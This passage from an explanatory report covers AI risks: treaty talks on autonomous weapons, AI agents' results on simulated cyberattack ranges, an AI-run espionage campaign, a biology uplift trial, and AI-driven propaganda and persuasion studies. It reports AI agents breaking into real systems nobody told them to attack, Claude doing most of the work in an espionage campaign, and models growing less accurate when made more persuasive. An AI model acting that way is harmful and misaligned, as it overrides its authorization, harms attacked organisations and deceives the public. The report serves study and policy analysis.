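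Other fears concern the number of weapons. Flying a thousand remotely piloted drones at once takes about a thousand pilots, while a small team might launch a thousand autonomous ones. That would remove most of the people who might refuse to take part, and it could let a militia or a criminal gang kill on a large scale. The UN's first resolution on autonomous weapons, described in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, mentions an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. If two autonomous forces faced each other, they might also respond to each other's moves faster than either government could intervene.

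### The replies

States that see no need for a treaty argue that international humanitarian law, which protects people in war, already applies. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. The ICRC agrees that this law applies, and thinks it already prohibits some autonomous weapons, such as those whose effects nobody can limit. The dispute is over whether general principles are enough without specific rules. Armies can interpret "feasible precautions" very differently, whereas a rule against autonomous weapons that target people leaves much less to interpret.

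Machines might also make fewer mistakes than soldiers. They don't panic or want revenge, and a drone can wait for a clearer view when a frightened soldier would shoot. The United States has stressed precision as a possible benefit. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) replies that promoters of new weapons often make such promises, yet the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought widespread devastation. That is a good reason to distrust the promise, but it doesn't show how autonomous weapons compare with soldiers, because people approved most of the strikes in those wars. A fair comparison would need error rates for people and machines in the same conditions, and no armed force appears to have published them.

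Verification is probably the most serious practical difficulty in regulating autonomous weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which the owner can change after an inspection. Limits on how long or how widely a weapon may search would be even harder to check from outside. Still, much of the law of war works without inspectors. When an army attacks a hospital, for example, prosecutors rely on evidence gathered afterwards. For an autonomous weapon, most of that evidence would be records held by the side that launched it.

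The ICRC proposes to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others by type of target, area, duration and situation. The ship's gun would remain legal, a drone that searches for tanks would be legal only within tight limits, and one that searches for soldiers would be illegal. The ICRC's preferred precedent is the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed before the weapons came into wide use. However, blinding lasers were easier to give up because no army depended on them.

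### The negotiations up to November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, but its resolutions can't oblige states to accept a treaty. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does.

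| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote totals hardly changed, but the request became much stronger. The 2023 text requested a report and states' views, while the 2026 text called for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the five opponents in October 2026 as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The United States had not voted against the 2023 text. China abstained both times.

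Meanwhile, a group of government experts in Geneva had been drafting possible terms for an agreement. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries accepted a text on 5 September. The draft that the ICRC reviewed in August would have prohibited weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, and required human judgement and control. It did not prohibit weapons that target people, and it no longer included a clause restricting attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC still considered it a strong enough basis for negotiations. RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates also removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike. By the end of the experts' last session, 76 states supported starting negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer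 robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

The treaty's five-yearly review conference opened on 16 November. Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, which held up the agenda on the first day. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate binding rules within a year. The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a much weaker decision. The parties will spend two years "elaborating" an instrument by consensus, and the expert group will recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

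Most accounts name Russia and the United States as the main opponents of a binding treaty, but the two countries behaved differently. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately delayed the talks, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. The positions of other military powers are less clear. The same report lists European and NATO states, Ukraine, China and Iran among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one, but also says that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. A government could hold both positions if it favoured a voluntary text but promised not to block a binding one. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) puts support for binding rules at nearly 100 countries, while the Guardian's account puts it at more than 100.

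Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The mandate commits the parties to work on an instrument, which earlier rounds of discussion had not done. But decisions still require consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028.

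Supporters of a treaty have a way around that veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, points to an article of the convention that lets a majority of the parties, at least 65, call a negotiating conference open to all states. Of the 76 states that had backed negotiations by September, 70 are parties, which is enough if they all supported a conference. Some of them may hesitate to join one that the main military powers would ignore. States took a similar risk in 2008, when they banned cluster munitions through a treaty negotiated outside the convention. Russia and the United States have not joined that treaty, and they would not have to join a new one on autonomous weapons.

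## Could AI help develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks on its own?

People still design and build autonomous weapons. AI could take over some of that work, and it could also attack an enemy's computers, which requires no physical weapon. AI can advise a person who does all the work, do some of the steps itself, or carry out the whole operation once a person has set the goal. By December 2026, AI agents could carry out complete attacks on simulated computer networks. In biology, models answer written questions better than experts, but a person still has to do the laboratory work.

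### From advice to a whole operation

The more of a cyberattack an AI agent can carry out, the less skill the attacker needs and the more time they have for other targets. Suppose someone wants to break into a company's network. A model that only advises can explain an error message, but the intruder has to understand the explanation and type every command. An agent that does part of the work might search for weaknesses overnight and leave the intruder to choose which to use. If the agent can carry out the whole operation, the intruder only has to name the company and wait for the result.

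A written exam tests what a model knows, but not how much it helps. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available means. To measure it, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who don't. To test whether an agent can work without people, they have to give it a goal and not intervene.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

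AISI, the British government's testing institute, tests AI agents working alone in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company and divides the attack into 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. An agent must complete every step to finish the range.

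| Reported in 2026 | Model | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, with 22 steps on average |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Finished 2 of 10 attempts, later 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 | Nearly completed the full attack |

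The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. GPT-5.5's first score comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the July result from The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

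Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the newer version would still have six or more of them about 18% of the time. Small improvements at each step also have a large effect on a long attack. If the steps were independent, an agent that got each one right 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts, and one that got each right 98.4% of the time would finish 60%.

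Spending more on computing power also helps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on the two ranges and found that each tenfold increase in the computing power an agent could use led to roughly the same amount of extra progress, without levelling off.

AISI also tracks a time horizon for narrower cyber tasks, at 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but it's unclear by how much, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

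The Last Ones is an easier target than a defended company's network. The agent starts with access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to obtain. Nobody monitors or defends the network, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

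### A harder range without a planted route

AISI spent five months building a range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Reviewers from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defence, had found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports.

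On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had succeeded in every completed run of the cybersecurity simulation, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with one more cut short by an unrelated fault, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

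A typical run took the newer model 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges.

Some test conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and the range had automatic protection software but no security team to respond to alarms. It was smaller than most real networks, and its security updates dated from before September. A faulty router setting also let the agents reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords. But AISI thinks a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide could have improved the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack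 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That description is reasonable for the models' skill at this task, but an alert security team could stop them in ways that Zero Energy did not test.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside AI evaluator Irregular, gives some reason to think AI could carry out cyberattacks on its own. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. In those tests, the model had become much better at finding ways in but hardly better at evading defences, scoring 52% on evasion compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, similarly said AISI's results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's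 Offensive Capabilities*.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the best-known case outside a test, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decisions per attack. People also chose the targets, so Claude did not run the operation alone.

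If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller because someone had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included made-up passwords or public information presented as secret.

Outsiders doubted the account. Yann LeCun suggested that Anthropic wanted to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence, but even if he is right about the motive, the account could still be true. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other defenders use to look for the same intruders. His objection is harder to answer, because the 80–90% figure is Anthropic's estimate from its own records, and outsiders can't recalculate it without them.

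AI assistance seems to have become common in more recent attacks, though these don't confirm Anthropic's percentage. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers used known weaknesses and did nothing ordinary intruders couldn't, but they worked faster, more persistently and more cheaply. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The government has not identified the tools, and the investigation continues. During tests, AI agents have also broken into real systems that nobody had told them to attack.

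### The trial with 153 novices

In biology, researchers can measure uplift by watching beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to have access to language models or only to the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks requiring skills that can serve either ordinary research or weapons development. The researchers registered their statistical plan before they learned who was in which group, and independent judges assessed the results.

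Four of the 77 people in the group with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). So few people finished that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate.

The group with language models did better on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, though this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In a later Bayesian analysis that combined the tasks, success on a typical one was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with language models. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, made no difference or more than doubled it.

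The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for those of late 2026. No model finished The Last Ones until April 2026, and by November two models were solving a much harder range. Models may not have improved as quickly in biology, but newer ones could still be better at diagnosing a failed experiment, and people have had another year to learn how to use AI. But a better model might change little if most of the novices failed because of poor manual technique.

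### What a model's answers leave undone

On AISI's written questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models have far surpassed those scores in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. But AISI says knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the help a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory. It also tests models on laboratory planning and troubleshooting, and has seen considerable progress in both.

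A would-be weapon maker has to obtain materials, and a supplier can refuse an order or report it. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. A beginner may not notice the mistake that ruined an experiment, and then can't describe it to a model. Finally, the maker has to test whether the product works, and no written answer can replace that. Testing takes time, requires equipment and may attract attention.

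Experts, who already have a laboratory and the skills to use it, may therefore gain more from AI than novices do. Suppose a project requires solving a knowledge problem and then doing the laboratory work. A novice might have a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 2% chance of doing the laboratory work successfully, or 0.2% overall. An expert might have 30% and 60%, or 18% overall. If AI raises both people's chance of solving the knowledge problem to 60%, the novice's overall chance rises to 1.2% and the expert's to 36%. The expert gains 18 percentage points and the novice only one, even though the novice's chance grows sixfold and the expert's doubles.

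These numbers are invented, but they show why a trial with novices can't settle how much AI adds to the danger. Novices still matter because there are far more of them. If a thousand tried, raising each one's chance of success by just one percentage point would mean about ten more successes. Developers have to consider both groups when they decide whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

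### Why autonomy came first in cyber

An agent can carry out a cyberattack entirely through software. It sends a command, often sees within seconds whether it worked, and tries something else. At one attempt a minute, it could make 900 attempts in 15 hours. A laboratory experiment that takes three days can be repeated only ten times a month, and each attempt uses materials and somebody's labour.

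Quick checking also makes cyber skills easier to train by reinforcement learning. A program can immediately check whether an agent has opened a protected file, but it can't predict from a written plan whether a cell culture will grow. Laboratory robots could narrow this gap, but someone would have to give an agent access to them and keep them supplied.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Models that can help intruders find security flaws can also help owners find and fix them. AISI spent two weeks using several models to search a test copy of its own research platform for flaws, and the model use cost less than £1,000. The models found several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users, and staff fixed them. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes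 the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. But defenders can search first. If one remaining flaw is enough to get in, the chance of a successful attack is

$$P=1-\bigl(1-q(1-p)\bigr)^{n}$$

- $n$ is the number of flaws at the start.
- $p$ is the chance that defenders find and repair any given flaw.
- $q$ is the chance that attackers then find a flaw that is still there.

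With 20 flaws and both chances at 50%, attackers get in 99.7% of the time. If better tools raise both chances to 99%, they get in only 18% of the time. But if the defenders repair nothing, $p$ is zero and the attackers are almost certain to succeed. On these assumptions, equally good tools favour defenders who repair flaws first, though real flaws are not independent and new software keeps adding more.

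Many organisations are slow to repair security flaws. Haigh wants them to deal with flaws in exposed systems within hours, not days. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* cites the NCSC's annual report, in which 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. A partial repair may not be enough. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an agent that saved time and money by building on the progress of a different, earlier agent.

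Defenders may also have only a short head start. Companies can restrict access to their newest models, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In July AISI found that an open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the leading models in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months for models released earlier. Haigh expects open-weight models to be able to solve something like Zero Energy during 2027.

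No published count shows whether attackers or defenders are gaining more from AI. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and judged 80 of them nationally significant, but these totals don't separate out the effect of AI or include attacks prevented because a model helped someone fix a weakness. The limited evidence suggests that AI currently favours attackers against badly maintained networks, where cheap, persistent searching finds old weaknesses. The balance is much less clear for well-run organisations. Haigh thinks the newest models could probably break into some British organisations unaided. He expects such attacks to be detectable, but someone would still have to respond in time.

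## Could AI run propaganda campaigns without people?

AI can already write propaganda and operate fake accounts with very little supervision, but people still set the goals, pay the bills and find an audience. An online campaign, like a cyberattack, happens almost entirely in software, but it is harder to tell whether it is working. A hacking agent can find out within seconds whether a password works, whereas a propagandist can't tell from view counts whether anyone's opinion has changed.

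### Which tasks can AI do alone?

A fake-news operation in rural Bangladesh was almost fully automated, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). One person's program prompted Claude to invent Bengali news in batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Other software turned the text into audio and video and scheduled the videos on YouTube well in advance. The operation produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, though Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection.

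Other campaigns automated different tasks. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a platform that sold election manipulation in Malaysia. A Chinese operation called Sneer Review used ChatGPT to write posts and then replies to them, as KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports.

| Task | What AI has done | What the campaign still needs |
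|---|---|---|
| Choosing audiences | Helped to profile voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies | Voter data and a political goal |
| Writing | Produced fake news in batches | Someone to decide whom to support or attack |
| Running accounts | Built software that managed about 1,000 fake accounts | Accounts that the platform hasn't blocked |
| Replying | Wrote comments under the campaign's own posts | Real people who want to talk |
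| Measuring | Built dashboards that count views and likes | Evidence about what people believe |
| Adjusting | Rewrote text for different audiences | Reliable feedback on what works |

Money also still matters, because AI makes a campaign's text cheaper but not its events. The pro-Kremlin network Rybar used ChatGPT to draft proposals for interference in Africa, according to Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign*. The plans included networks of local agents and large events, and one project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

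### What the persuasion experiments found

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

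The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to use facts and evidence, which raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Giving the models information about the person added only about 0.4 points, which counts against the popular fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting their individual psychology.

Models were often less accurate in the settings that made them more persuasive. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, so the number of inaccurate claims rose from about two to nine or ten. But the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make information up, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. The inaccuracies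 seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

Conversations with AI can also shift opinions about candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested short conversations during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

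None of this showed whether AI was better at persuading than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested that in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, helped to choose the issues and could win up to £1,000.

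| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours, with access to the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
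| AI | Instructions to use information | About 13 to 14 |

The AI systems' advantage came from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The gap might be smaller face to face, because people talk several times faster than they type, but the experiments did not test this.

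In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. The result shows that the effect isn't limited to survey answers, though persuading someone to give away a small bonus is easier than changing a vote.

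### The AI swarm argument

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), including Bostrom and Marcus, expect AI to do more than win individual arguments. The essay, published in Science in early 2026, defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

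Such a swarm could imitate a grassroots movement. People judge a claim partly by how many others seem to believe it, which is sensible if those others made up their own minds. Suppose each independent commenter is right about a disputed claim 60% of the time, and a reader starts with no opinion. If ten commenters agree, the odds that they are right are about 58 to 1. If one operator controls all ten, they count as one opinion at most, and the odds are no better than 1.5 to 1. A reader who mistakes them for ten independent people will be far too confident.

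Real campaigns have already shown some of these abilities. Anthropic found about 70 fake news sites with invented journalists, more than 250 commenting accounts, and articles whose tone was adapted for different regions. The Bangladeshi operation needed little oversight. In the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, agents also coordinated in large numbers and invented fake people.

Nobody has publicly documented a swarm that combines all five abilities and changes what a community believes. Schroeder and colleagues also predict that swarms could run millions of small experiments on their messages and gradually alter a community's norms. They say these harms depend on how platforms are designed and governed. A particular obstacle is the lack of feedback on whether a message persuades people. Agents can learn which messages earn clicks, but people also click on messages they find ridiculous.

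### What real campaigns achieved

Companies often use the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, to rate how far a campaign spreads. None of the five operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Two years later, OpenAI found that two Chinese campaigns about tariffs and data centres had little or no effect, according to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026). But in October 2026, OpenAI gave its first rating of 5 to a Russian campaign. WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) and CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describe that campaign and a separate Iranian one.

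| Campaign | Main use of AI | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Rybar (Dagens) | Posts, comments and plans | From 57 to more than 150,000 views for posts from one prompt |
| Malaysian platform (Anthropic) | Software, fake news and false dossiers | No sign of spread to real communities, and unverified claims of millions of views and likes |
| Russian state media (Anthropic) | Articles, headlines and captions | About 2,000 views for one matched post, and some text used on air |
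| Iranian fake journalists (CNA) | Editing and pitching articles | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Russian front organisation (CNA) | Mostly internal reports | Public comments by politicians in several countries |

The Russian operators said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera supporters from entering the country. The campaign also ran a fake research centre with local staff who apparently did not know whom they worked for. WXXI News reports that AI-generated fakes made up a minority of the work, so the campaign with the highest rating was far from automated.

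OpenAI also found that stories placed in established media reached more people than fake accounts did. Established media already have an audience, which a new fake account has to build. Russian state media and campaigns that borrow a respected name have the same advantage. The International Burke Institute, at the centre of another Russian campaign, listed at least three experts who had never heard of it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

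These reports are hard to interpret because they include only campaigns that somebody caught, which may be the clumsier ones, and because the operators exaggerate their success. The Russians asked ChatGPT to find events they could claim credit for, and Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that internal documents used misleading calculations to inflate success. Even a rating of 5 doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the scale only measures how far a campaign spread.

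### GoLaxy and propaganda at home

Inflated claims are also a problem with the best-known evidence about China. In August 2025 the New York Times reported on 399 pages of documents from GoLaxy, a company that grew out of a state research institute. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes GoLaxy's main product, the GoPro propaganda system. DiMolfetta's *Researchers detail new 'gray zone conflict' in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* reports that the company held profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other Americans.

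Researchers at Vanderbilt University concluded that GoLaxy had apparently run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Defense One (2025) reports that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control of the company. The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell, but weak evidence of how well its methods worked. The persuasion experiments suggest that detailed profiles may do little to make an argument more persuasive, though a government could use them in other ways, such as deciding whom to threaten.

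Governments have more power over audiences at home, where they may control broadcasters, schools and internet platforms. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a Chinese industry in which private companies carry out censorship, surveillance and propaganda for the state. Because censors there can remove opposing views, AI propaganda doesn't have to prevail in open debate.

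Iranian institutions used Claude for propaganda at home and abroad. According to Anthropic, one network paid to promote its messages on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, and campaigns attacked the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority. In Malaysia, someone using the election platform requested a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account, though he may not have known about it. Schroeder and colleagues consider domestic politicians and parties major sources of disinformation, so a defence aimed only at foreigners would miss much of the problem.

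### From a paid conversation to an election

The laboratory results don't transfer directly to society. Participants earned about £12 an hour to hold conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, while most people ignore strangers who want to discuss politics online. A rough estimate of the effect on a whole population is

$$\Delta=r\,s\,k$$

- $\Delta$ is the average change in agreement across the population.
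- $r$ is the share of people who have the conversation.
- $s$ is the immediate shift among those people.
- $k$ is the share of the shift that remains when it matters.

If 1% of adults had one of these conversations just before a vote, and agreement among them rose by 12.9 points, average agreement across all adults would rise by about 0.13 points. That rise might not change votes, since people can agree more with a policy and still choose the same party.

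The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation decision. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but the researchers did not test that.

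Reach varies much more than persuasiveness. Rybar's most-viewed post got at least 2,600 times as many views as its least-viewed one, and the difference seemed to depend mainly on the account's follower count. In the debating experiment, the AI's effect was only about 1.6 times that of the elite debaters. So a propagandist would usually gain more from a popular account than from a better argument.

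Earlier fears of online manipulation also went beyond the evidence. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign in which 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder's group responds that the campaign relied on people, who are slow and expensive, and may also have aimed to spread distrust. AI removes much of the labour cost. A hundred thousand 14-minute conversations would take people more than 23,000 hours. Software can hold them all at once, but it still can't make anyone take part.

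Companies behind popular chatbots don't have this problem, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to their products every week, sometimes about politics. If an owner or a government slanted the answers, $r$ could be far larger than 1%, and one company's chatbot might affect more people than a thousand fake accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

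### Harm that vote counts would miss

A campaign could also do damage without persuading anyone of its message, and an election result may not show that damage. If people learn that many online comments are fake, they may stop believing the real ones, and genuine protesters may have to prove that they aren't bots. Schroeder and colleagues argue that some operators might even welcome exposure, because it spreads this confusion.

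AI propaganda could reduce public trust, but the effect is hard to measure. Trust in the media, science and government was falling before generative AI, so a further decline wouldn't show that AI had caused it. Losing trust in anonymous comments may be healthy if readers turn to sources that correct their own mistakes. It would be much more worrying to find that people had also stopped believing accurate reporting, especially where they had seen more AI propaganda.

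Propaganda can also contaminate the text that AI models learn from. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that are hard to use and get few visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that its main audience is the software that collects training data. If developers don't filter it out, a chatbot could repeat the network's false stories to people who have never visited the sites. This contamination is easier to test for than a loss of trust, because researchers can ask new models about known false stories and compare their answers over time.

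### What detection and labels can do

Older detection methods look for accounts that behave too much alike, and they still catch careless operators. Anthropic, for example, noticed that the 70 fake news sites had published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another. But AI can vary the wording and timing, and real activists also post the same message at the same time when they organise a protest.

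When fake accounts are rare, even an accurate detector would wrongly flag many real people, just as a weapon used to find a few fighters in a crowd would mislabel many civilians. If 1% of a million accounts are fake, a detector that catches 90% of them and mistakes 1% of real accounts for fakes would flag 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 real ones. A platform could use it to choose accounts for closer inspection, but not to ban them automatically.

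AI companies have other evidence, because they can see what operators ask their models to do. OpenAI caught the Russian operators partly because they used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Companies lose this evidence when operators run open-weight models on their own computers. In the 2025 experiments, software that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of a much larger commercial model.

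Labelling text as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling did not reduce the effect of AI messages, and Lin and colleagues' participants changed their views even though they knew what the AI was trying to do. Labels don't help readers spot false claims either. In the 2026 experiments, whether people thought their AI partner had made things up had almost no connection with how many of its claims were inaccurate.

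Schroeder and colleagues recommend requiring stronger proof that an account belongs to a real person, while still letting people stay anonymous in public. This requirement would make a thousand fake accounts much more expensive. It could also exclude people without identity documents and endanger dissidents if a government obtained the records. It would have done little against the Russian research centre in Latin America, whose employees were real people.

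## How are dangerous abilities assessed before a system is used?

AI companies and governments test models before release so that they don't discover a dangerous ability only after a real attack. They usually start with a particular harm, work out which ability it would require, and test whether the model has it. Someone then has to use the result to decide on safeguards or release.

### From a harm to a decision

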